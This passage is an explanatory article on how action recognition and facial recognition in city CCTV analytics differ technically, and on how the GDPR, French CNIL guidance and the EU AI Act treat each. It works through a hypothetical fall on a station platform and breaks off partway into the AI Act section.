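# Action recognition and facial recognition in urban video analytics: where one ends and the other begins

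## What the software computes, from camera to alert

A large city can have thousands of closed-circuit television (CCTV) cameras, and a control room has far fewer people than screens. Operators therefore add software that analyses the video and sends an alert when something on a preset list happens. Tools that flag actions, movements, crowding or abandoned objects are called behavioural analytics. One of these tools, action recognition, assigns a label such as "falling" or "fighting" to what a person in a video is doing.

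Facial recognition compares a face with stored faces to verify or find out who a person is. Like action recognition, it starts with pixels from a camera, sometimes the same camera, and ends with a message on an operator's screen. The steps in between differ a good deal, and most disputes about whether a product "recognises people" concern one of those steps.

### From a moving body to a label

*Human Action Recognition from Point Clouds over Time* (2025) describes two main approaches to action recognition. Some models take raw video as input, while others take skeleton data, which records the positions of a person's joints over time but not the person's image. Skeleton models need less computing power, and their developers often present them as the private option.

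In *From Skeletons to Semantics*, Sethupathy, Dumka and Schagen (2026) describe a skeleton system from end to end. They built it at the IT services company Sopra Steria as a demonstrator for stations, city centres and event venues, and it runs on a small computer next to the camera.

The first step is person detection. A neural network draws a box around each region of the frame that probably shows a person and gives it a confidence score. This step obtains no information about anyone's face, as Ragazzi, Kuskonmaz and colleagues point out in *Biometric and behavioural mass surveillance in EU member states* (2021), a report for the Green group in the European Parliament. Detection alone is enough to count passers-by.

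The next step is tracking. The detector processes each frame separately, so another program links the boxes across frames by giving each box the number of the best-fitting box in the previous frame. A traveller becomes, say, track 7. Sopra Steria's tracker also uses low-confidence boxes, so that someone who briefly passes behind another traveller keeps the same number. The number applies only within one camera's view. Matching people between cameras, called person re-identification, requires additional software.

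Pose estimation turns each person into a stick figure. Products differ in the order of the steps; Sopra Steria's network finds people and their joints in a single pass, before tracking. The system uses 17 points: the nose, eyes, ears, shoulders, elbows, wrists, hips, knees and ankles. *Interpretable Human Activity Recognition for Subtle Robbery Detection in Surveillance Videos* (Cazáres Leyva, Gachuz Davila and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for snatch-and-run robberies, built in Mexico City, that uses the same points. The five points on the head record only positions, so a "left eye" entry in a data specification does not indicate facial recognition.

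A single frame is rarely enough to tell what a person is doing. Someone halfway to the ground may be falling, sitting down or picking up a coin, so the classifier takes a sequence of poses. Sopra Steria's classifier outputs a probability for each action in a fixed list of 60 or 120 that comes from its training data. Cazáres Leyva and colleagues instead use measurements that a human can check, such as hand speed, arm extension and the distance between two people. They divide distances by torso height so that the values are comparable for people near the camera and far from it. Ten of these measurements go to a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees to choose the label.

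Labels can change from frame to frame, and an alarm that responded to every change would be useless. The robbery detector therefore triggers only when a minimum number of frames within about 0.4 seconds are labeled "robbery". *Pose-Based Fall Detection System* (2025), a design for elderly care, uses a vote over a 20-frame buffer. The alert goes out after this check, and the robbery detector stores a clip of the scene as evidence.

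On a standard laboratory dataset of 60 actions, skeleton models label about 93% of clips correctly, according to figures that Sethupathy and colleagues collected. Uncontrolled footage is harder to classify. Cazáres Leyva and colleagues tested their detector on 47 clips from the internet, and by their reported rates it caught 10 of the 17 robberies and raised false alarms on 5 of the 30 harmless scenes. The test was small, but such errors have general causes. A skeleton doesn't include objects such as a wallet, so a theft can look like a handshake. Sethupathy and colleagues also saw shadows produce extra skeletons. These errors matter for identity too, because the usual remedy is to have a person review the footage, which shows faces.

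Another remedy is to give the software more information. Sethupathy and colleagues also tested a vision-language model, which takes images and a written instruction such as "detect aggressive behaviour" and returns a description in words. It processes the whole scene, including clothing, objects and any visible face. It was slower than the skeleton system (5.5 seconds from scene to result, against 2.5) and needed about seven times the memory, so they propose running the skeleton system all the time and having it trigger the vision-language model for selected moments. A supplier of such a hybrid could truthfully say that its continuous monitoring uses stick figures, but the part that analyses the selected moments would still process the whole image, including any visible face.

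### From a face to a match

Face detection is the step people most often mistake for facial recognition. It locates faces in a frame, as a phone camera does when it draws a rectangle around a face, but it doesn't tell one face from another. Software that blurs faces to protect passers-by has to detect them first, so a face detector in a product is by itself weak evidence that the product does facial recognition.

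Recognition starts when the software crops the detected face, aligns it and converts it into a template, a list of numbers that it can compare with other templates. The conversion is done by a neural network, which developers train on many pictures of many people until it produces similar lists for the same person and dissimilar lists for different people. No single number in the list represents the width of the nose or the colour of the eyes.

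Templates are small. In *City Sentinel*, Shabir, Fatima and colleagues (2026) describe a surveillance platform they assembled largely from open-source components. Each of its templates consists of 512 numbers and is about 2 kilobytes in size. They calculate that templates for 100,000 enrolled people would take up about 200 megabytes of memory, which an ordinary laptop has to spare. A template works only with the algorithm that produced it, so a police force that changes its algorithm has to compute new templates from the original photographs, as British Transport Police's *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026) explains. Although a template is not a picture, researchers can reconstruct a face image from it. *CLIP-FTI* (2025) does this and tests whether the reconstructions pass as the enrolled person.

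The software can use the template for verification or identification. Verification checks a claimed identity with a one-to-one comparison, as when a phone compares the face in front of it with its owner's. Identification is a one-to-many comparison. *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks* (2026) defines it as comparing the new template with every entry in a gallery, the stored set of templates, and ranking the entries by similarity. A police watchlist is one kind of gallery. Unlike people who cooperate with a phone's camera to unlock it, people who walk past a street camera usually have not agreed to this comparison.

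A system can identify people without knowing their names. Ragazzi and colleagues give the example of a shop that records its visitors and looks for those who come back. The shop may never learn their names, but it still singles them out, meaning it treats each person as distinct from all others.

Every comparison yields a similarity score, and a threshold turns the score into a match or no match. No threshold is naturally correct, because a lower one finds more of the people in the gallery but also flags more strangers. Developers commonly test faces of people who are not in the gallery and set the threshold so that only a chosen share of them score above it; *CLIP-FTI* uses shares of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%. *Position* (2026), a paper on age-estimation software, puts the best current face recognition below 1% false non-matches (missed genuine pairs) at a false match rate of 0.01%.

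Those are benchmark figures. In City Sentinel, the system by Shabir and colleagues, the match rate for enrolled people was 91.2% with frontal, well-lit faces, roughly 75% in dim light, and 52% when a mask or similar covering hid part of the face. The system uses a threshold of 0.35, but *Contamination at the Operating Point* (2026) warns that thresholds do not transfer to a different face detector or even a different crop size. A buyer should ask for the two error rates at the chosen threshold, measured on the buyer's own installation.

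After tests found bias in searches of the UK's Police National Database, the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher match threshold, and forces complained that they then got too few leads, according to Biometric Update's *London police facial recognition expansion casts wide net*. In live facial recognition, the Metropolitan Police reports false alerts for 0.0003% of more than three million faces, or about ten people. Eight of the ten were Black, the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reported in October 2025. The force replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant.

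Some searches use no threshold. *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), an evaluation of facial recognition algorithms by the US standards institute NIST, calls a search with a threshold above zero "identification" and one with a threshold of zero "investigation". In an investigation, the software returns the nearest candidates even if the person is not in the gallery, and a human has to decide whether any of them is the person.

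### A fall on a station platform

In this hypothetical example, a woman walks along a station platform, slips and stays down. Two programs receive video of her at 30 frames a second. One is an action recognition system with the settings that Sethupathy and colleagues chose. The other is a facial recognition system operating under the policy that the British Transport Police drew up for a railway pilot in February 2026. The scores below are invented.

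The action recognition system has followed the woman as track 7 since she came into view. For each frame, it stores 51 numbers: two coordinates and a confidence value for each of 17 joints. A buffer holds the latest 100 frames of this data, a little over three seconds' worth, and the system sends them to the classifier about once a second. After the fall, the classifier gives scores of 0.41 to "falling down", 0.17 to "staggering" and 0.02 to "touching another person's pocket". The system adds these scores because all three actions are on the designers' list of those that deserve a warning. The total of 0.60 exceeds the limit of 0.5, although no single score does, so an amber warning appears on the dashboard with a line of text, a thumbnail and a video clip.

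That record does not include her identity, but the clip may well show her face, and the published design sets no date for deleting the clip. A fall detector does not have to save a clip. *Stereo Vision-Based Fall Prediction and Detection using Human Pose Estimation* (2026) describes one that discards the colour frame after processing. Its operator has no picture for identifying the woman or checking whether she really fell.

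Any facial recognition of the woman has probably happened before she falls. According to the police policy, the face should be nearly face-on to the camera, and current systems typically need 20 to 100 pixels between the centres of the eyes. A camera can't reliably capture either when she is lying on her side. A wide view of the platform may not provide enough pixels even while she is standing, because a typical 2-megapixel camera covers only three or four people side by side at the necessary resolution.

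If she did pass through the zone where the camera can capture faces well enough, the software computes her template and compares it with the watchlist. The force normally compiles this list from custody photographs, and it typically holds several hundred to a few thousand people. In a simplified example with three numbers per template and three people on the watchlist, her template is (2, 1, 2).

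The similarity measure in City Sentinel is the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers:

$$S = \frac{x \cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}$$

The top line is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists. The bottom line is the product of the lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Every list in this example has length 3, so the bottom line is always 9.

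| Watchlist entry | Template | Sum of products | Similarity | At a threshold of 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 2, 1) | 4 + 2 + 2 = 8 | 0.89 | Alert |
| B | (1, −2, 2) | 2 − 2 + 4 = 4 | 0.44 | No alert |
| C | (−2, 2, 1) | −4 + 2 + 2 = 0 | 0.00 | No alert |

An officer now sees her image next to the photograph of A and decides whether to approach her. A threshold of 0.40 would have produced an alert for B as well, and a threshold of 0.90 would have produced no alert, even if she is A. If A had not been on the list, the highest score would have been 0.44 and the software would have deleted her template immediately.

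An alert is a reason to look more closely, and it can be wrong in predictable ways. *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026), a High Court judgment on live facial recognition in London, describes one such case. Near London Bridge station in February 2024, the software matched Shaun Thompson with a man on the watchlist who turned out to be his brother. Officers doubted that they had the right person, but they still questioned him, made him prove his identity and threatened him with arrest when he declined to give fingerprints.

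The two programs leave the following behind.

| Step | What the software computes | What remains, and for how long |
|---|---|---|
| Action: detect and track | A box and a track number | The link between frames, while tracking lasts |
| Action: estimate the pose | 17 joint positions per frame | A 100-frame buffer, dropped once she has been out of view for more than 60 frames (two seconds) |
| Action: classify | Probabilities for 60 or 120 actions | The resulting risk level, if there is an alert |
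| Action: send the alert | A warning with a text summary | Clip and thumbnail, with no deletion date in the design |
| Face: find the face | A box around the face | Ordinary CCTV footage, normally up to 31 days |
| Face: compute the template | A list of numbers | Nothing without an alert; otherwise up to 24 hours, longer if the law requires it as evidence |
| Face: compare | A similarity score per watchlist entry | The watchlist, for up to 24 hours after the deployment |
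| Face: send the alert | A possible match for an officer to review | Biometric data as for the template; a log of the deployment for longer |

If a person is not on the watchlist, the system deletes her face template almost immediately, while the clip from the fall detector may be stored for months. Retention periods alone therefore do not distinguish facial recognition from action recognition.

### Four questions to put to any system

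The example suggests four things to find out about a product, whatever its brochure calls it.

1. Does it compute something specific to one person? A box and a track number are not specific, since anyone who had walked in at that moment would have become track 7. A face template is. Skeleton data are the difficult case, because 100 frames of joint positions amount to 5,100 numbers about one body and its way of moving, and whether they identify her is something to measure. *Position* supplies a yardstick from face verification. If a model's output carries no information about identity, then at a setting that falsely matches only 1% of strangers it will also reject nearly all genuine pairs.

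2. Does it keep what it computed? Seconds, 24 hours and "no date set" are very different answers, and a supplier should give one for every item: joint positions, templates, clips, logs. Prompt deletion limits later misuse. It does not undo the computation, and that was part of the complaint in the London case, where the claimants objected that the police extract biometric data from crowds of people whom they do not suspect of anything.

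3. Does it compare the result with anything? Ragazzi and colleagues note that face and object detectors work without any database of known individuals. Facial recognition for identification cannot do without a gallery. The gallery need not come from the police, however, and it need not exist beforehand. The shop in their example builds one from its own visitors, and *Impact Analysis of Facial Recognition* counts following a face through several video images as a use of facial recognition in its own right.

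4. Can someone link the result to a name? A watchlist entry normally leads straight to one. An action alert can get there by a detour. UK police forces routinely search images of unknown suspects against photographs taken on arrest, according to evidence on the website of the UK Parliament, so a still from a clip may be all they need. Databases offer another way. Shabir and colleagues run violence detection and facial recognition on one platform. Their face matches point to a table of enrolled people and their violence detections go into a separate table, but the platform records camera and time for its detections. Anyone with access to both tables could look up whose face the same camera had matched when the violence label appeared.

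The fall detector keeps the joint positions of the woman on the platform for a few seconds and doesn't compare them with a gallery. Whether those positions are specific to her is not settled, and the detector can lead to her name only through the clip. The facial recognition system always computes a template specific to her and compares it with a gallery. The score determines whether the system keeps the template and whether it leads to a name.

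### Why the answer matters

Lawmakers have placed strict conditions on software that identifies people, and in some jurisdictions they have banned it. The EU AI Act prohibits most police use of live facial recognition in public places. In Britain, the transport police need written authorisation for each deployment, normally from a superintendent. They must also put up signs for the public and give reasons for judging that less intrusive methods would not work. These restrictions often don't apply to software that detects falls. According to Sethupathy and colleagues, the legal basis for automated behaviour analysis in public spaces is still evolving in many regions, though some places, such as the German state of Hesse, have explicit rules.

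Suppliers therefore have a commercial reason to describe their products as action recognition, which gives buyers a reason to check. Buyers can't tell much from looking at the camera. Computer Weekly reported in June that the Metropolitan Police plan to mount facial recognition cameras on lampposts and other street furniture in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026.

Defenders of the separation between action recognition and facial recognition argue that software cannot identify a passer-by if it reduces people to boxes and joints, discards these within seconds and has no gallery of known faces. They say that treating it like facial recognition would deprive stations of a useful alarm without protecting anyone's identity.

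Critics reply that the way people move may identify them, and that an operator can later add facial recognition to the same cameras. Many consider constant automated judgement of behaviour in public to be mass surveillance, whether or not the people are identified.

Both sides can cite a trial in Rotterdam that Ragazzi and colleagues studied. Streetlamps with cameras and microphones were meant to detect suspicious behaviour before burglaries, and the system recorded no characteristics specific to an individual. During the trial, the local police expressed interest in accessing the cameras. The trial ended in March 2021 without enough data for the software to distinguish suspicious movements. When Ragazzi and colleagues published their report that October, the equipment was switched off but still in place.

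## Applying European data protection law

The fall detector on the station platform measured a woman's body for a few seconds and did not compare the result with anything. Whether European law treats the detector like facial recognition depends mainly on two articles of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Police work falls under the Law Enforcement Directive, a companion law with nearly the same wording. Neither law has a category for action recognition, so a lawyer has to work through four questions.

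1. Is the footage, or anything the software computes from it, personal data? If not, neither law applies.
2. Is any of it biometric data, as Article 4(14) of the GDPR defines the term?
3. Does the operator process the biometric data in order to identify people uniquely? If so, Article 9 prohibits the processing unless an exception applies.
4. Does the system comply with the rules for all personal data, biometric or not?

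A supplier who calls a product "non-biometric" is answering the second or third question, but not the fourth. In 2025, the fourth question was enough for the French authority to reject a camera that stored no images.

### Is the footage personal data?

Personal data is any information about a person who can be identified, directly or indirectly. Seban & Associés (2021), a French law firm, explains that a recognisable face is personal data because it allows indirect identification. The firm cites a 2014 case from the Czech Republic in which the EU Court of Justice applied the data protection rules of the time to video surveillance. Identification does not require a name, since the GDPR's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, mention singling out as one way of identifying someone.

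Video analytics software can process personal data even when its output contains none. To produce a count such as "43 people in the hall", a camera has to film those 43 people and a detector has to process the images. The French data protection authority, the Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL), looks at the whole process. Its summary of the applicable law, *Caméras « augmentées » sur la voie publique* (2024), starts from the position that augmented cameras capture and analyse personal data. CNIL uses this term for cameras with automated image analysis that does not identify people biometrically. It recommends deleting the source images almost immediately as a safeguard, but deletion does not take the system outside data protection law.

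Data from some sensors are harder to classify. Ragazzi and colleagues found it an open question whether the data from the Rotterdam streetlamps were personal at all. The Paris transport operator RATP asked CNIL about time-of-flight sensors, which measure distance by timing reflected light and produce a depth map instead of an ordinary image. CNIL (2025) concluded that whether such data are anonymous depends on the context in which the operator uses the technology. For instance, a depth map of a packed platform may identify nobody, while one of a staff corridor with three people on the rota could identify each of them. A supplier therefore cannot certify a sensor as anonymous without knowing where it will be installed.

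### The definition of biometric data

Article 4(14) of the GDPR defines biometric data as personal data "resulting from specific technical processing" that relate to a person's "physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics" and "allow or confirm the unique identification" of that person. It gives facial images and fingerprint data as examples.

The first clause excludes plain footage, because a recording alone doesn't measure a person's characteristics. The guidelines on video devices from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where the EU's national authorities agree on common guidance, require such a measurement. Pose estimation meets this requirement by turning a body into 17 pairs of coordinates, so action recognition from skeleton data falls under the first clause.

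It also meets the second clause, which includes behavioural characteristics. People disagree about how broadly this clause applies. La Quadrature du Net (2024), a French digital rights group, filed a complaint about a project that was to link abandoned bags with their owners and follow those owners through existing cameras. The project was a technical evaluation without live alerts and kept footage for up to 14 days. Its promoters called the data "non-biometric" because the characteristics were not strictly specific to one person. But the second clause does not require a characteristic to be unique to one person. A stride is a behavioural characteristic even if a thousand people share it, and the third clause covers whether it is distinctive enough to identify anyone.

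La Quadrature's campaign stretches the clause the other way. Technopolice's *Projet de loi relatif aux Jeux Olympiques et Paralympiques de 2024* (2023), a dossier for members of the French parliament, counts direction of travel, posture and gestures as behavioural data, along with clothing and accessories. The first three are things a body does, but a yellow T-shirt is a weaker candidate because its wearer can take it off and someone else can wear it.

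The remaining part of the definition of biometric data is that they "allow or confirm" a person's unique identification. "Confirm" refers to verification, as when a phone checks its owner's face before unlocking. "Allow" could mean either that someone could use the data to identify a person or that someone does process them for that purpose. If the joint positions in skeleton data are enough to pick one person out, the first reading makes them biometric whatever the operator intends, while the second does so only if someone tries to identify a person from them.

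The text favours the first reading. In Article 4(14), "allow" describes the data, and the definition does not mention a purpose. Article 9 covers biometric data processed "for the purpose of uniquely identifying a natural person". If the definition already contained that purpose, the legislators would have had no reason to add it in Article 9. The recital on photographs also supports this reading, since it refers to technical means "allowing the unique identification or authentication" of a person.

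The best evidence for the second reading is in the EDPB's guidelines, where the EDPB writes that footage is not biometric data unless someone has processed it "in order to contribute to the identification of an individual". This makes purpose part of the definition. However, the sentence is about biometric data "under Article 9", so the EDPB may be treating the two provisions together.

Skeleton data may well meet the definition of biometric data if measurements show that the data identify people. Article 9(4) would then allow member states to add conditions, but meeting the definition alone would not trigger the prohibition.

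### The purpose of identifying

An operator whose system falls under Article 9 needs both one of the article's exceptions, such as explicit consent, and a legal basis under Article 6. Meeting both requirements is very hard in a public place. According to the EDPB, people do not make their sensitive data public by walking into a camera's view, and private operators of biometric video will usually need explicit consent from everyone the system captures.

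The EDPB's examples show when Article 9 applies under the purpose test. A shop that adjusts its advertising to the apparent age and gender of the person in front of the screen is outside Article 9, provided that the system creates no templates for identifying people and processes no other sensitive data. If the shop instead stores templates to detect returning visitors, it falls under Article 9 "from the start", even if it never learns their names. A hotel that uses facial recognition to greet its VIPs needs the consent of every guest, because the system has to examine every guest's face to find the VIPs.

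The EDPB considers a shop's facial recognition unlawful if it captures passers-by who have not consented, even if the shop deletes their templates as quickly as possible. An operator therefore cannot defend its system by arguing that a non-matching template existed for only a fraction of a second.

The fall detector is not among the EDPB's examples, but the same reasoning gives an answer for it.

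| System | Measures bodies or behaviour? | Aims to recognise a particular person? | Under Article 9 as biometric data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCTV that only records | No | No | No |
| Advertising screen that estimates age and gender | Yes | No | No |
| Fall detector that discards the skeleton | Yes | No | No |
| Shop system that detects returning visitors, without names | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Facial recognition with a watchlist | Yes | Yes | Yes |

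Everything here depends on the purpose listed in the third column, and a purpose is easier to write down than to verify. A buyer should therefore check whether any of the system's functions is meant to establish that the person now in view is the same person it detected earlier. The platform tracker does this to a limited extent, but it drops the link soon after the woman leaves the view. If the system stored measurements of her body to find her again in the ticket hall, it would be doing what the returning-visitor system does.

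Article 9 can also apply when a system processes other kinds of protected data. The EDPB counts a hospital camera that monitors a patient's condition as processing health data, and it warns that footage of identifiable people at a strike can reveal political opinions. Footage that shows someone in a wheelchair is not in itself sensitive data. The same fall detector could therefore be outside Article 9 in a station but subject to it on a hospital ward.

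### When the police operate the system

Which law applies depends on who operates the camera and why. The GDPR applies to a transport company that wants to send a first-aider to someone who has fallen, while the Law Enforcement Directive applies to a police force that wants to detect fights to prevent or prosecute offences.

Article 3(13) of the directive repeats the GDPR's definition of biometric data, and Article 10 repeats the purpose condition but sets a different rule. Police may process biometric data to identify someone uniquely only where this is strictly necessary and appropriate safeguards exist. One of three grounds must also apply, and consent is not among them: a law authorises the processing, the processing protects someone's vital interests, or the person has manifestly made the data public.

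The French version of "strictly necessary" is "absolute necessity". Technopolice takes this to mean that the processing is lawful only if no less intrusive method would achieve the aim. It doubts that automated analysis of behaviour in public could ever meet this test, because police can nearly always achieve the aim another way, even if less conveniently.

But this standard applies only if a system falls under Article 10. According to the EDPB's guidelines on police use of facial recognition, completed in May 2023, software that detects abnormal behaviour or violent events need not count as a biometric system that processes sensitive data, provided that it does not aim to identify anyone uniquely and involves no other sensitive data. Under the same guidelines, the ordinary data protection rules still apply, and if the police combine the detector with a system that identifies people, the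 combination can count as facial recognition. A fight detector that automatically sends its clips to a face search would be an obvious example.

### How CNIL separates the two kinds of camera

CNIL published its final position on augmented cameras in July 2022, after a public consultation on a draft. According to a summary, *CNIL's position on "smart" cameras in public spaces*, the position covers software that detects objects or suspicious events, or that describes people by age group, gender or behaviour. It excludes biometric recognition, including facial recognition, which CNIL deals with separately.

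CNIL, in criteria restated in its 2024 summary, considers a system biometric if the data concern physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics and the purpose is to identify or authenticate a person uniquely. Its infographic gives a simpler distinction, in which a biometric camera compares templates while an augmented camera categorises and analyses. Software that labels a walk as "staggering" belongs to the augmented category, whereas software that identifies the person from the same walk performs gait recognition and is biometric.

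The French retail federation PERIFEM, in its *Réponse à consultation* (2022), welcomed CNIL's initiative as a first step towards greater legal certainty. France's national digital ethics committee, CNPEN (2023), pointed out that sex and age, which CNIL had listed among the attributes a camera might estimate, are biometric indications.

CNIL still treats data as biometric only if it allows a person to be uniquely identified. An estimate of someone's age comes from their body, but it does not qualify because it places them in a group with millions of others.

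In its public answers about the cameras at the Paris Olympics, CNIL gave three reasons for treating facial recognition as a separate risk: it could end anonymity in public places; it relies on a face, which people cannot change; and it makes errors that vary with gender and skin colour. The first two reasons distinguish facial recognition from action recognition. The third is less convincing because action recognition also makes errors, as the Mexican robbery detector did.

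The biometrics company IDEMIA (2023) objected from the opposite side. It regretted that CNIL had left facial recognition out of the consultation and called it one of the functions of the future for augmented video. It added that, under current law, most video analysis does not use biometric data. IDEMIA has an interest in selling facial recognition, so its forecast is not neutral, but its response suggests that at least one large supplier sees the separation as a product of current law and would like it relaxed.

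### The critics' argument

Critics of CNIL's approach think it gives too much weight to the fact that the software does not name anyone. Technopolice campaigners argue that the software applies technical processing to video of bodies and their behaviour, then isolates one person from everyone else in view so that a guard can act on that person. They consider this unique identification, whether or not anyone learns who the person is.

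According to the EDPB, a system can process biometric data to identify people without knowing their names. A shop that recognises returning visitors by their faces falls under Article 9 of the GDPR, even though all of them may be anonymous. A supplier therefore cannot claim that it doesn't process biometric data just because it doesn't store names.

The next step in the argument is weaker, because the shop's system recognises a returning visitor, whereas a fall detector only establishes that somebody is on the floor. Two paragraphs before the passage that Technopolice quotes, the EDPB states that Article 9 does not apply when the purpose is to distinguish categories of people without uniquely identifying anyone. "Person on the ground" is a category, even if only one person is in it at the moment. Singling that person out is a good reason to treat the data as personal, which is the context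 in which the GDPR's recitals mention singling out, but Article 9 also requires the purpose of unique identification.

Technopolice's second argument for such cases rests on the word "allow" (*permettre* in the French text). It argues that guards who receive an alert will want to check the person's papers or make an arrest, so the software allows identification at a later stage. The definition, however, requires the processed data themselves to allow identification. A guard who goes to the woman on the platform can ask her name, but the label "falling down" does not help identify her. If later identification by a human were enough, almost any alarm triggered by a human body would be biometric.

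The argument is much stronger against search tools. One of Technopolice's examples is software that finds every man in a yellow T-shirt and black trousers who passed through an area in the last 24 hours. Police who run that search usually want one particular man, so the purpose is identification, or close to it. It is still doubtful whether clothes are a bodily or behavioural characteristic, but there is much less doubt if the tool also uses build or gait.

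France's Defender of Rights, an independent public watchdog, gives the critics limited support. A report from the office, available on the government information site Vie publique, distinguishes three types of biometric system: authentication, identification and evaluation. The office's later survey lists the detection of abnormal behaviour in supermarkets under evaluation. But the survey deliberately uses "biometric" in a broader sense than data protection law does. The passage that Technopolice quotes from it explains that, under that law, the characteristics these systems analyse become biometric data when the processing makes unique identification possible. The survey is therefore evidence that evaluation deserves attention, but much weaker evidence that Article 9 already covers it.

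The best-known official document on the critics' side is a joint opinion on the proposed AI Act, issued in June 2021 by the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions. They called for a general ban on the automated recognition of human features in publicly accessible places, including faces, gait, voice and other "biometric or behavioural signals". They also called for a ban on systems that use biometrics to sort people by ethnicity, gender, or political or sexual orientation. Ragazzi and colleagues made a similar recommendation that autumn, and agreed with European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, that it makes no difference to people's rights whether identification happens live or afterwards from recordings.

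All of these were proposals for new law. The EDPB signed the joint opinion while its own guidelines left the sorting of people into categories outside Article 9, which is consistent only if the ban was meant to add something. When it adopted the final police guidelines, EDPB (2023) repeated its call for a ban and did not claim that one already existed. The debates on the AI Act point in the same direction. Members of the European Parliament proposed a new term, "biometrics-based data", for bodily data that do not serve unique identification. Technopolice presented this as a way to end a sterile dispute about the GDPR. A simpler explanation is that the existing definition did not reach far enough. (The AI Act now has a definition of its own.)

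The critics' definitional argument therefore holds for software that tries to find the same person again, but not for a detector that labels an action and keeps no data about the body. A court could still take a broader view, because the EDPB's guidelines do not bind judges. In January 2023, La Quadrature's campaigners described cases against systems in Marseille, Moirans and Vannes that aimed partly to obtain such a ruling. An operator that keeps skeleton data for months would be unwise to rely solely on the narrow reading.

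The critics' objection to the purpose test is stronger than their objection to the definition. The same joint positions can move from outside Article 9 to inside it because someone in the control room decides to use them differently, with no visible change on the street. A promise about purpose is therefore worth little unless the system's design and logs make it possible to check.

### Why a non-biometric system can still be unlawful

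Some French tobacconists installed augmented cameras to help them refuse sales to minors. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin, the cameras scan a customer's face, estimate whether the person is over 18 or 21, and show a green or red light. They neither store nor transmit the images.

Under the EDPB's reasoning about advertising screens, the tobacco shop cameras should fall outside Article 9 of the GDPR, because they place customers in an age group and do not recognise them. Lewis Silkin still calls the data biometric, using the word more loosely. According to the National Committee Against Smoking's *“Augmented” cameras in tobacco shops* (2025), CNIL published its position on 11 July 2025 and found the cameras neither necessary nor proportionate. That finding did not depend on classifying the data as biometric.

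CNIL reasoned that the camera can only estimate an age, so the tobacconist must still ask for an identity document when proof is needed, and the scan then adds nothing. Yet the camera analyses the face of every customer, including 70-year-olds, and none of them has a practical way to refuse. CNIL also worried that people would get used to such devices. It acknowledged that local processing and rapid deletion reduce the risk, but they do not make the scan necessary.

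A fall detector has a better case for being necessary. Staff cannot watch thousands of screens, and no equivalent of an identity card will tell them that someone is lying at the far end of a platform. But its operator has to support that case with evidence, including evidence of accuracy. A detector that misses many falls, or sends staff to people who are only tying their shoelaces, may not be necessary in the legal sense, even if it reveals little about anyone's identity.

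Most augmented cameras also cannot accommodate the right to object. Article 21 of the GDPR lets people object to certain kinds of processing, and CNIL insists that they must be able to do so effectively. But a camera cannot ignore a passer-by who has objected unless it first recognises that person, which would defeat the purpose of objecting. CNIL concludes that such systems need a legal instrument under Article 23 that sets the right aside, justifies doing so and provides safeguards. French public bodies can adopt one themselves within their own field of responsibility, but not for policing.

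CNIL requires an act of parliament for video analytics used in policing, because the French constitution reserves rules on fundamental liberties to the legislature. This applies even when the software has little to do with anyone's identity. For example, a municipality may not run software on its street cameras to detect illegally dumped rubbish without a specific law. In 2023, France passed such a law for security at large events, and it explicitly bans biometric processing.

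The law is less strict about video analytics used for statistics. A metro operator may, for example, count passengers and display which carriages are emptiest. It may exclude the right to object only if the results are aggregated and anonymous and the processing does not serve an immediate operational decision. A fall detector does not qualify, because its purpose is to send someone to the platform. A people counter would not qualify either if the operator connected it to an alarm that dispatches guards when the hall fills up.

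Authorities and courts have applied the necessity requirement to systems that identify nobody. Technopolice recounts that CNIL issued a warning to the city of Valenciennes over its automated video surveillance, partly because the city had neither proved the need for it nor documented the lack of alternatives. In December 2020 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, faulted the interior minister for failing to show that police could not keep order at demonstrations without drones. In 2018 an appeal court in Nantes required a municipality to justify ordinary CCTV, without analysis software, with evidence such as local crime statistics. An operator that wants to add action recognition to its cameras should expect to produce at least as much evidence: figures on how often people fall or fight at the site, how long staff now take to notice, and what a cheaper measure such as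 an extra patrol or a help button would achieve.

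## Applying the EU AI Act

An operator that can show its fall detector is necessary must also check the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and regulates AI systems mainly by their purpose. The Act bans a short list of practices and classes certain other uses as high-risk. High-risk uses remain legal under the Act, but suppliers and operators must meet requirements on matters such as accuracy and human oversight. For some systems the only duty is to inform people, and the Act does not regulate most software.

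Two European Commission documents help with borderline cases. *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explains the bans, and *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains the high-risk list. Neither binds the courts. The draft came out for consultation in May 2026, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year.

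### A wider definition of biometric data

Article 3(34) of the Act repeats the GDPR's definition of biometric data almost word for word, omitting only the condition that the data "allow or confirm the unique identification" of the person. According to the Commission's 2026 draft, the omission is deliberate, because the Act is also meant to cover systems that use bodily data for purposes other than identifying people.

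The dispute about what "allow" means therefore does not arise under the AI Act. The joint positions of the woman on the platform come from technical processing and describe how her body moves. They are also personal data as long as someone can link them to her, for instance through the stored clip. Meeting these conditions makes them biometric data under the Act, even if nobody could identify her by her movements. A supplier that correctly describes a product as non-biometric under the GDPR could be wrong to describe it that way under the AI Act.

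Recital 14 of the Act mentions categorisation and emotion recognition as uses of biometric data, which would make little sense if only identifying data counted. A supplier might still argue for that narrower reading, since the same recital calls for the term to be interpreted in the light of the GDPR's definition.

Meeting the EU AI Act's definition of biometric data has few consequences by itself. The Act's duties depend on whether a system uses that data to identify people at a distance, sort them into categories, or infer their emotions or intentions. A separate ban on predicting crime applies whether or not a system uses biometric data.

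### Remote biometric identification

The Act defines remote biometric identification as identifying people at a distance, without their active involvement, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. A fall detector has no such database and is not designed to identify anyone, so the definition does not cover it.

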